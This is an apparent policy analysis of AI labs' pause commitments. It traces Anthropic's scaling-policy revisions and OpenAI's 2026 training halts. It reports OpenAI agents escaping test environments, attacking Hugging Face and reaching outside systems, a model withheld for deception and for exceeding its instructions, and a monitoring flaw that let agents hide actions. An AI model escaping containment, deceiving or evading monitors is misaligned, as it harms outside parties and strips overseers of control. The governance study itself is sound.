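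A lab that writes a capability threshold has to make the same choice with much less information. Regulators could test their indicators against hundreds of failed banks, but no lab has a record of past catastrophes. If the lab sets the threshold low, several harmless models may cross it and staff may stop taking it seriously, but if it sets the threshold high, it may already have a dangerous model when the first clear signal comes. Two triggers would reduce the problem. An early one could require smaller steps, such as more testing and faster work on safeguards, and a later one could require the pause. The bank rules also have a series of triggers, but all of them depend on capital, so the early steps came late too.

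The Council put the procedures on hold even though the deficit figures were public and newspapers followed the dispute closely. Embarrassment works poorly when the people who would have to impose a penalty may soon need the same leniency. A pact under which AI labs judged one another's compliance would have this weakness, especially if several expected to reach a threshold at around the same time.

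Having an outsider decide seems to help, but the bank regulators were outsiders too, and they often waited. They did better where the law required specific actions by set deadlines. The medical trial's board was independent and had a specific question to answer at each meeting. Pilots have neither advantage. They judge their own approach in the last minutes of a flight, and many believe their company won't reprimand them for landing.

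Five cases can't establish which of these features matters most, because they differ in too many ways. They are also a biased sample. GAO examined the bank rules because hundreds of banks had failed, and Vaughan studied Challenger because it was lost. If regulators had closed every weak bank in time, or if NASA had postponed the launch and replaced the seals, few people would have written about it. The medical trial was chosen because its rule worked. We therefore can't use the share of failures among the five to estimate how often organisations keep their limits in general. AI companies' record on earlier pledges is closer evidence about what a lab will do.

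Counting how often organisations stop at their limits also misses the effect a limit has before anyone reaches it. A bank that keeps extra capital to avoid the first threshold has responded to the rule, though no regulator ever had to enforce it. Similarly, a lab might finish its safeguards early to avoid a pause. An outsider who saw only that the lab had never paused could not easily tell whether the commitment had worked or had never been tested.

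Comparing airlines may be more informative than comparing industries. A couple of airlines told the foundation's researchers, off the record, that their crews go around in nearly every case where the rule requires it. Blajev and Curtis do not name these airlines or publish their data. If the figures are right, pilots doing the same job under similar rules comply about 3 percent of the time at most airlines and almost always at a few, so pressure on pilots does not fully explain the low rate. Blajev and Curtis recommend that an airline set a target for compliance and follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. They also recommend automatic warnings where the aircraft can provide them, because these do not require a junior pilot to challenge the captain.

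## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to its removal in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, reached its ninth version on July 8, 2026. In the first four versions, from September 2023 to May 2025, Anthropic promised to stop training if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. The fifth version, in February 2026, replaced that promise with two much narrower ones. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, so anyone can check how the promise changed as the company came closer to having to keep it.

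### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Its best model at the time, Claude 2, was ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real danger yet. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic listed the security it needed before training an ASL-3 model and the further protections it needed before releasing one.

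Anthropic then promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without improvements in methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that passed one test could therefore be trained with four times as much before the next and still be safe.

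If a model triggered a warning in testing and the security for the next level was unfinished, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if the test turned out to be too sensitive, but only after writing better tests and formally updating the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would immediately lock down the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

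Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause, during which its business partners would keep the models they already had. It described its main ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

Anthropic measured the risk from its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, and explained in a footnote that counting those systems would invite a "race to the bottom". Another company's dangerous model would therefore not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency" where AI could help in the defence, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so in consultation with governments and make its case public as far as possible.

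The announcement was more tentative than the policy. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, but it also called the commitments its "current best guess" and expected to correct course. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

### A wider exit in 2024

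Version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024, and made the policy stricter in one way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) committed the company to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was comfortably below that threshold. OpenAI's framework has no such rule for unclear results.

The policy kept the promise to pause but gave Anthropic more ways to avoid pausing. Anthropic could keep using a model that required ASL-3 safeguards if it found interim protections that were quicker to put in place and gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, which it thought would rarely be necessary. Meanwhile, it would pause training of any model at least as capable as that one until it met the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic also replaced its 2023 promise to plan its finances around a possible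 pause with a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about pauses.

A footnote made the exception much wider. In 2023 Anthropic had reserved it for something like a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe. The new exception applied if another frontier developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. An ordinary competitor could meet those conditions. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in response, on the grounds that its own model would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This reversed the reasoning of the 2023 footnote, but Anthropic did not include it in the list of notable changes at the back of the document.

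In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed four small lapses from the policy's first year, information that few companies volunteer. One round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It extended the deadline to six months and dropped the margin, which it said the science could not yet support. Both changes are defensible, since a rushed test may miss more than a late one, but in each case Anthropic relaxed a rule it had found hard to keep.

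### A narrower security standard in May 2025

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so that it would always know the next limit. It dropped this promise on March 31, 2025. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. Anthropic instead promised to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

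Six weeks later, on May 14, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which sets out the kinds of thieves it must protect its model weights from. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model. Later that month, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

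Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that the threats in question did not justify protection against these insiders. It said that someone seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to get it by tricking a model than by stealing one, and that few employees were able to do the latter. Karnofsky has since given a more practical reason for the change. Some people had thought the goal was to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had.

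Both reasons may be true. But if the earlier standard covered those employees and Anthropic couldn't meet it, the policy would have required interim protections or a pause in training. Anthropic changed the definition less than three weeks before it switched on the safeguards, and so avoided finding out which of the two it would have needed.

### Version 3.0 and what replaced the pause

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research, at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect two weeks later, dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI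 progress into one. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic also stopped promising the formal case for a model's safety that the lower threshold would have required, although it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

The new policy has two lists of safeguards. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, including keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep the risk low, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. A Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports are meant to keep up the pressure on the company. In the Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify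 their risks.

Two promises to delay remain in an appendix, both about models that reach the higher research threshold. Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and to keep delaying for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for the model's safety, until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good as theirs.

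Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and it has no duty to wait without clear evidence. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models already pose a danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, and the company must describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals'.

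### Versions 3.1 to 3.3

Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic had ruled out pausing. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated April 2, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. It described this as a clarification, but it would be hard for anyone to show that the company had not strongly considered a pause. In August 2026, Anthropic thought no pause was needed.

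Version 3.1 also redefined the research threshold. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. In 2024 the company defined a doubling relative to the average pace from 2018 to 2024. It now compares progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, a figure outsiders can hardly check.

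Version 3.2, dated April 29, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This is the clearest gain in outside oversight since February, though a reviewer can only criticise a decision. In version 3.3, dated May 26, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and how it reports on individual models between Risk Reports.

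| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, short of an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Use interim protections, and pause training of comparable models until security is ready | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if it acknowledges the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals are careful | No promise to delay |
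| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, and "strongly consider" a pause in other cases | No promise to delay |

### Anthropic's reasons

When it published version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had once expected capability thresholds to give clear signals for action. When a model reached one, the company would adopt the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade governments and other labs to do the same. But the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to help determine the risk from biological weapons, but the risk was still unclear afterward. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in.

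Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could provide the safeguards that later thresholds would require. The ASL-3 protections had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, but the research organisation RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

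Anthropic argued in the policy itself that if one lab paused while its rivals continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

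Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. He says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He could see no way to have the security those thresholds required ready by then without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something close to one. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

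His account fits what happened at ASL-3, where the evidence was just as unclear but the safeguards were manageable, and Anthropic adopted them as a precaution. Karnofsky was arguing for a change he wanted, and he has a family interest in the company, but his description of the pressure is unflattering to Anthropic. His account is a good argument against letting a lab decide whether it must pause. It is a weaker argument for removing the promise to pause, since Anthropic could have given the decision to people with less to lose, as the sponsors of the hormone trial did when they relied on an independent monitoring board.

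### The critics' case

Many critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had let people understand the old one. One recalled employees saying that the scaling policy, unlike vaguer assurances that the company would not advance the state of the art, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold Anthropic to. Another had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the if-then structure, which many saw as the point of the policy and some had relied on when choosing jobs.

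Karnofsky answered that a completely new kind of policy was bound to change dramatically, and that he would never have agreed to revise only the details. He said there was probably some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but he couldn't recall seeing such promises himself. Other employees may have made them before he joined.

Critics also disputed whether Anthropic had ever committed to pausing. One defender of the old policy pointed out that it had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. A critic replied that it left out the most important condition, that the company's leaders would still have to think pausing was a good idea at the time. This is Hobbes's objection, and the events of February 2026 support it as far as the formal rule goes. But the rewrite took Karnofsky about a year of effort, so the old promise did make the policy somewhat harder to change.

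Another criticism concerned the idea that careful labs were losing ground to careless ones. One critic argued that a lab is careful because of what it does, so if it drops its limits to keep up with a reckless competitor, there is less reason to call it careful or to think the world benefits from its staying ahead. Anthropic can reply that it has kept its current safeguards and still publishes more about its risks than it has to. That reply will be harder to make if it releases a model whose dangers it admits it cannot contain.

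### GovAI's analysis and the November 2026 statement

Williams and Freund published their assessment with GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but speak only for themselves. Their first reaction was negative, because they think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise. Breaking the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and actually pausing would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that a Risk Report that admits a high risk but defends the release would have the same effect.

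They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks, which they think was the best of the three. They don't consider a smaller promise that the company could realistically have kept, such as a pause of fixed length. They do say Anthropic could have made more commitments of its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level.

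They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Meta dropped "stop development" from its sentence on critical risk six weeks after version 3.0. Nothing shows that Meta was following Anthropic, but the timing is consistent with the idea that retreating is easier after another company has done it.

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026).

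The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They probably all believe that Anthropic's reputation for safety is better than its conduct deserves, but a group this mixed can't all want the company to pause. Anthropic's answer on the pause itself is the argument about rivals that it gave in February.

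### Testing the four explanations

Anthropic may have removed its promise to pause because it had misjudged its own willingness to keep it, faced circumstances it could not have expected, learned something new, or never meant the promise to be binding. What it wrote in 2023 and 2024 is stronger evidence against some of these explanations than others.

Changed circumstances are the weakest explanation for the promise's removal. In 2023 Anthropic foresaw that other companies might build catastrophic models, and said this would not excuse it from keeping its promise. In 2024 it foresaw the same thing and reserved the right to lower its safeguards. In 2026 it declined to promise anything in that case. Its position changed although the prospect of competition stayed much the same. The political outlook for regulation turned out worse than Anthropic had hoped, but the 2023 promise did not depend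 on regulation, and Karnofsky himself says the poor outlook had been clear for some time by 2026.

New information is a more plausible explanation for the removal. In 2023 Anthropic called its tests of dangerous abilities "fundamentally difficult", yet it designed a procedure in which an investigation during a pause would settle whether the model was dangerous. It evidently did not expect to remain unsure after nine months and a large trial. Discovering that it could undermined its plan to persuade others, because a lab that pauses on unclear evidence may look alarmist. But this does not explain why Anthropic had to remove the promise, since the 2024 version already required it to assume the worst when the evidence was unclear.

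The difficulty of the later safeguards was partly foreseen. Anthropic warned in 2023 that higher levels might require research breakthroughs. Karnofsky recalls believing early on that no lab could protect its weights from state attackers if powerful AI came soon, and supposing that people would eventually find a solution.

The claim that the policy was never binding fits the 2024 text better than the 2023 text. In 2023 Anthropic promised to arrange its finances for a pause, which it had little reason to do if it meant only to describe its current plans. The 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, and Williams and Freund also describe it as narrow, though Karnofsky says Anthropic always warned that it might revise its key commitments if other developers had none like them. Karnofsky is right that the board could always amend the policy and that the announcement prepared readers for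 changes. The most natural reading of the 2023 documents is that the promise bound the company until the board changed it, and that Anthropic expected to change the details.

If Anthropic meant what it wrote in version 1.0, it foresaw the pressure from rivals and expected to withstand it. By 2026 it no longer expected to. That looks like overconfidence about future restraint, which probably contributed to the promise's removal, along with what Anthropic learned about its tests. But nobody has seen Anthropic reach a trigger with its safeguards unfinished and carry on. It openly withdrew the promise beforehand, which shows more self-knowledge than waiting would have.

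Anthropic may also have changed its mind about whether pausing unilaterally is right, not only about whether it could bring itself to do so. The timing fits either explanation. Karnofsky began pressing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened and three months before the ASL-3 safeguards were needed, so he was not looking for a last-minute excuse. But while Karnofsky, its main adviser on the policy, was arguing for removing the promise to pause, Anthropic published two more versions that still contained it, and readers could not have known about his position.

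### Evidence that would tell them apart

In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. Some of the best evidence of whether its leaders took that promise seriously is probably in the company's files, including any records that it held money in reserve or warned investors and large customers in writing that training might stop. If nobody ever made such a plan, the promise was weaker from the start than it looked.

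Dated forecasts would help too. A 2023 estimate that a pause was likely even if rivals pressed ahead would point to overconfidence, while an estimate near zero would suggest that the people who made the promise knew it was mostly for show. Letters to job candidates could settle part of the dispute over who promised what to whom. The records of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would show whether people came up with the argument about unclear tests before or after deciding that a pause would be too expensive.

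Anthropic's future conduct may be more revealing than any of these, because version 3.0 contains a test of the company's main argument. Anthropic says it cannot promise to stop while careless rivals are close behind, but it promises to delay if it has a clear lead. If it finds itself well ahead with a highly capable model and unfinished safeguards, and it waits, then competition was the obstacle. If it instead decides that its lead is not clear enough, the better explanation is that it misjudged its own willingness to stop.

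## OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. Less than six months later, OpenAI built a model that might have crossed the Critical threshold, which was still in OpenAI's framework. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped or held back parts of its most advanced work several times and cancelled one model shortly before its planned release.

OpenAI's written threshold caused only some of its pauses in 2026. In July and again in September, unreleased OpenAI models got out of the closed environments where the company was training or testing them and reached outside systems without permission. OpenAI stopped some work because of these incidents, and some because its staff judged that a model or its safeguards were not good enough. Only the pauses that the threshold caused are direct evidence that a conditional pause commitment works.

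### July 20 to August 18

According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut them down. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

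In late July, OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. In early August, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research", but OpenAI did not disclose the length of the pause until August 18, after it had ended.

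On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model. The next day, it announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Work that met them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the slowdown as required by the framework, and suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

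The two-week pause therefore began before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, and the company later described the pause as a response to the July incident. On August 18, however, it gave both the incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down. A reader of that announcement could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the framework had caused the pause.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. The run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI first wanted to see from smaller runs how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on August 28 but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. OpenAI did not say when this hold began, but if it began on the day of the discovery in July, it lasted 39 days.

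### Astra is rated Critical

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In tests by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI trained some of those safeguards into the model. In a test that used techniques for getting around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High. In another test, which imitated the conditions of the July incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that could stop a task and initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities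 to a small group of testers.

The model went on sale as GPT-6 Astra within days. By September 11, Android Authority had mentioned the launch, so OpenAI released Astra at most five weeks after announcing that it might be Critical.

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it never stopped all work on Astra. When it announced its doubts on August 7, it was already introducing stricter controls, and it restarted the large training run four days before it announced the Critical rating. It announced the rating and the approval of the safeguards in the same post, so it never announced a period in which Astra was Critical and lacked adequate safeguards.

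This does not show that OpenAI broke its rule. It slowed down while the rating was still in doubt, earlier than the rule clearly required. A company trying to avoid a pause could have put off the question by spending August on more tests. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule would have made OpenAI stop work it wanted to continue.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it. According to Axios, most of the document dated from 2023, when its Critical thresholds described hypothetical models. The changes OpenAI announced in August made its practice stricter. For models at least as capable as Sol, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools. It also required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. But it is hard for outsiders to hold a company to a new standard when the company both sets the standard and decides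 whether it has been met.

One of the new procedures handles uncertainty better than the framework does. The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run (Fortune, 2026). A stopped run is much easier to restart than a cancelled product, so staff are probably more likely to follow the procedure.

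### September 20 to October 1

Despite OpenAI's August measures, another model got online without permission on September 20, 23 days after the company restarted its large run. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

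OpenAI also said publicly that it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then carrying out further simulated attacks on the system. This stop resembled an if-then commitment more than any other that year, since OpenAI had written down an assumption, an event disproved it, and the company stopped until it had a remedy. But its framework did not list such an event as a trigger for stopping, and OpenAI itself judged whether the remedy worked.

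During the halt, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's test environments and found more unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the incident, with internet access barred. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covered the company's October 23 announcement of the restart.

The halt did not stop OpenAI from launching two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the incident (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

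### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

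OpenAI's framework has no capability threshold for deception, so this decision was a judgment about the company's own alignment tests. It was probably commercially difficult. Gangwar writes that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, which would have been its main selling point. But customers who buy a model for that purpose also have the most to lose if it deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

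| What OpenAI stopped | How long | Cause | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, from late July | The July incident | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
| Astra work that fell short of new controls | From August 7; much of it still paused on August 18 | A possible Critical rating | Work could resume once it met the controls |
| The largest planned training run | Until August 28, at most 39 days | The incident, Astra's abilities and a judgment that OpenAI needed more evidence of alignment | New safety and security requirements |
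| Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Until October 1, about eleven days | The September incident | Fixes and simulated attacks |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | A judgment about its behaviour in tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead |

OpenAI has given few figures for the losses and delays these measures caused. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards. It also estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and this demand continues after a pause ends. At the end of November it added that the September halt had done real harm to its competitive position, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Without figures for lost sales or release delays, outsiders cannot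 say how much OpenAI sacrificed.

### The case that OpenAI kept its word

On the favourable reading, OpenAI wrote down a danger in advance, found signs of it in a valuable model, and acted within a day. It informed the White House and the public. It held back its largest training run and, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, was moving resources towards safety. The following month it gave up a model it had been about to sell.

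OpenAI did this even though it was preparing for a stock market listing and its closest rival had announced no similar pause. Hobbes's objection to self-imposed rules suggests that a company will change an inconvenient rule before having to obey it. OpenAI did announce that it would rewrite its rules, but only after it had begun to slow down, and its interim rules were stricter than the old ones.

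Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. As quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period. By that measure, a short pause is long enough if the labs meet those standards before it ends.

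The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the favourable reading too. OpenAI confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, which would be odd if the aim was publicity. OpenAI also cannot recover the sales the model would have made that autumn, whereas it can resume a paused training run where it left off.

### Doubts about the cause and the length

Toner's standard also shows the main weakness of the August pauses, which is that OpenAI itself decided when its environments were secure enough to resume. Less than a month after the large run restarted, a model got out again. The company may have been honest but overconfident about its safeguards. An outside reviewer with no interest in restarting might have asked for more tests, but could also have missed the same gap.

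The incidents also weaken the evidence because the most clearly documented halts, in late July and September, followed breaches that had already happened. A conditional pause commitment is supposed to take effect earlier, when a test shows that a model could do serious harm. The August 7 slowdown comes closest to this, but it is the hardest to measure because some work on Astra continued and OpenAI did not publish how much it had stopped.

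Chief executive Sam Altman described the company's policy in similarly loose terms, writing in August that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". A promise to pause is most useful when leaders don't feel uneasy, because those who do may well stop anyway.

A less flattering possibility is that OpenAI paused because it lacked computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra in September left OpenAI so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position might be glad to run fewer training jobs and use the chips to serve paying customers.

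The timing doesn't fit the summer pauses, though, because OpenAI had not yet released Astra. The September halt followed a documented security failure, which can explain why it began without a shortage. Spare chips could still have meant that OpenAI gave up less by halting than it seemed to. Only records of how OpenAI used its computing power during those eleven days could show whether they did.

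Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. By August, OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior staff working on safety or ethics had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort but argued that more researchers would have left without it. So the pause may have offset some of its disadvantages for OpenAI by helping it keep people it needed. A promise can still influence a company with such mixed motives, but the company's behaviour is then weaker evidence of what it would do if a pause brought it no benefit.

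Outsiders also learned of the two-week pause only after it had ended, and of the October restart three weeks after it happened. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

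OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes a programme in which METR and three other organisations evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme could make a future pause easier to check, although OpenAI would still decide when to stop or restart.

These doubts apply more strongly to some stops than to others. The July and September halts were real, but they are evidence of how OpenAI responds to a breach. The August slowdown is evidence that a written threshold can affect a lab's decisions, though it was a partial stop of uncertain size. The loss of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a product even when no written threshold requires it.

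### Anthropic's position in August

On August 14, four days before OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out in a 186-page report. According to Axios, Anthropic argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause.

This could be correct. A pause commitment applies when safeguards are not ready, so a lab whose safeguards work has no reason to pause. But the argument depends on Anthropic following its own procedures. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after Anthropic accidentally gave them internet access. Unlike OpenAI's models, they had not broken out of a closed environment, but the mistake shows that a good safeguard can fail if someone doesn't apply it.

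Two companies are too few to show that a promise to pause explains the difference in their behaviour. OpenAI still had a rule about halting and Anthropic had dropped its own in February, but OpenAI had also suffered a much more serious breach, and its unreleased models were showing, in Altman's words, "various degrees of misalignment".

By the end of November, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic had said that it delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by six weeks and that no incident prompted the delay. This is longer than any of OpenAI's temporary stops whose length is known, and slightly longer than the hold on OpenAI's largest run, which lasted at most 39 days. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying without knowing what else it was doing in those weeks. But the delay suggests that a lab can slow down without having promised to, so a promise is not the only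 thing to look for when predicting restraint.

### Stopping for weeks while rivals continue

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading lab will sometimes stop valuable work for safety, contrary to the most cynical prediction. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would stop for a year. Doubling the length of a pause probably more than doubles the harm to the company. In the first few weeks, a company can release models it has already finished, and few customers notice that it isn't training the next one. After several months, it may have nothing new to sell while a competitor does, and it may begin to lose staff and investors.

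OpenAI's pauses in 2026 each lasted only a few weeks. Its rivals were free to continue throughout, but they had little time to benefit. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, the same month as its widest halt, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI's engineers could also fix the problems quickly by separating a training run from the internet, adding monitors, and testing the result. A lab would face a harder choice if it needed protection against the most capable state attackers. RAND considered such protection impossible for now, so nobody could tell the lab's leaders or investors when the pause would end.

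OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons of its own to stop. After the July incident it had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another breach would have added to its embarrassment and perhaps its legal trouble. A company has a weaker interest in waiting when the main danger is that a stranger might use its model to make a weapon, because other people would suffer most of the harm.

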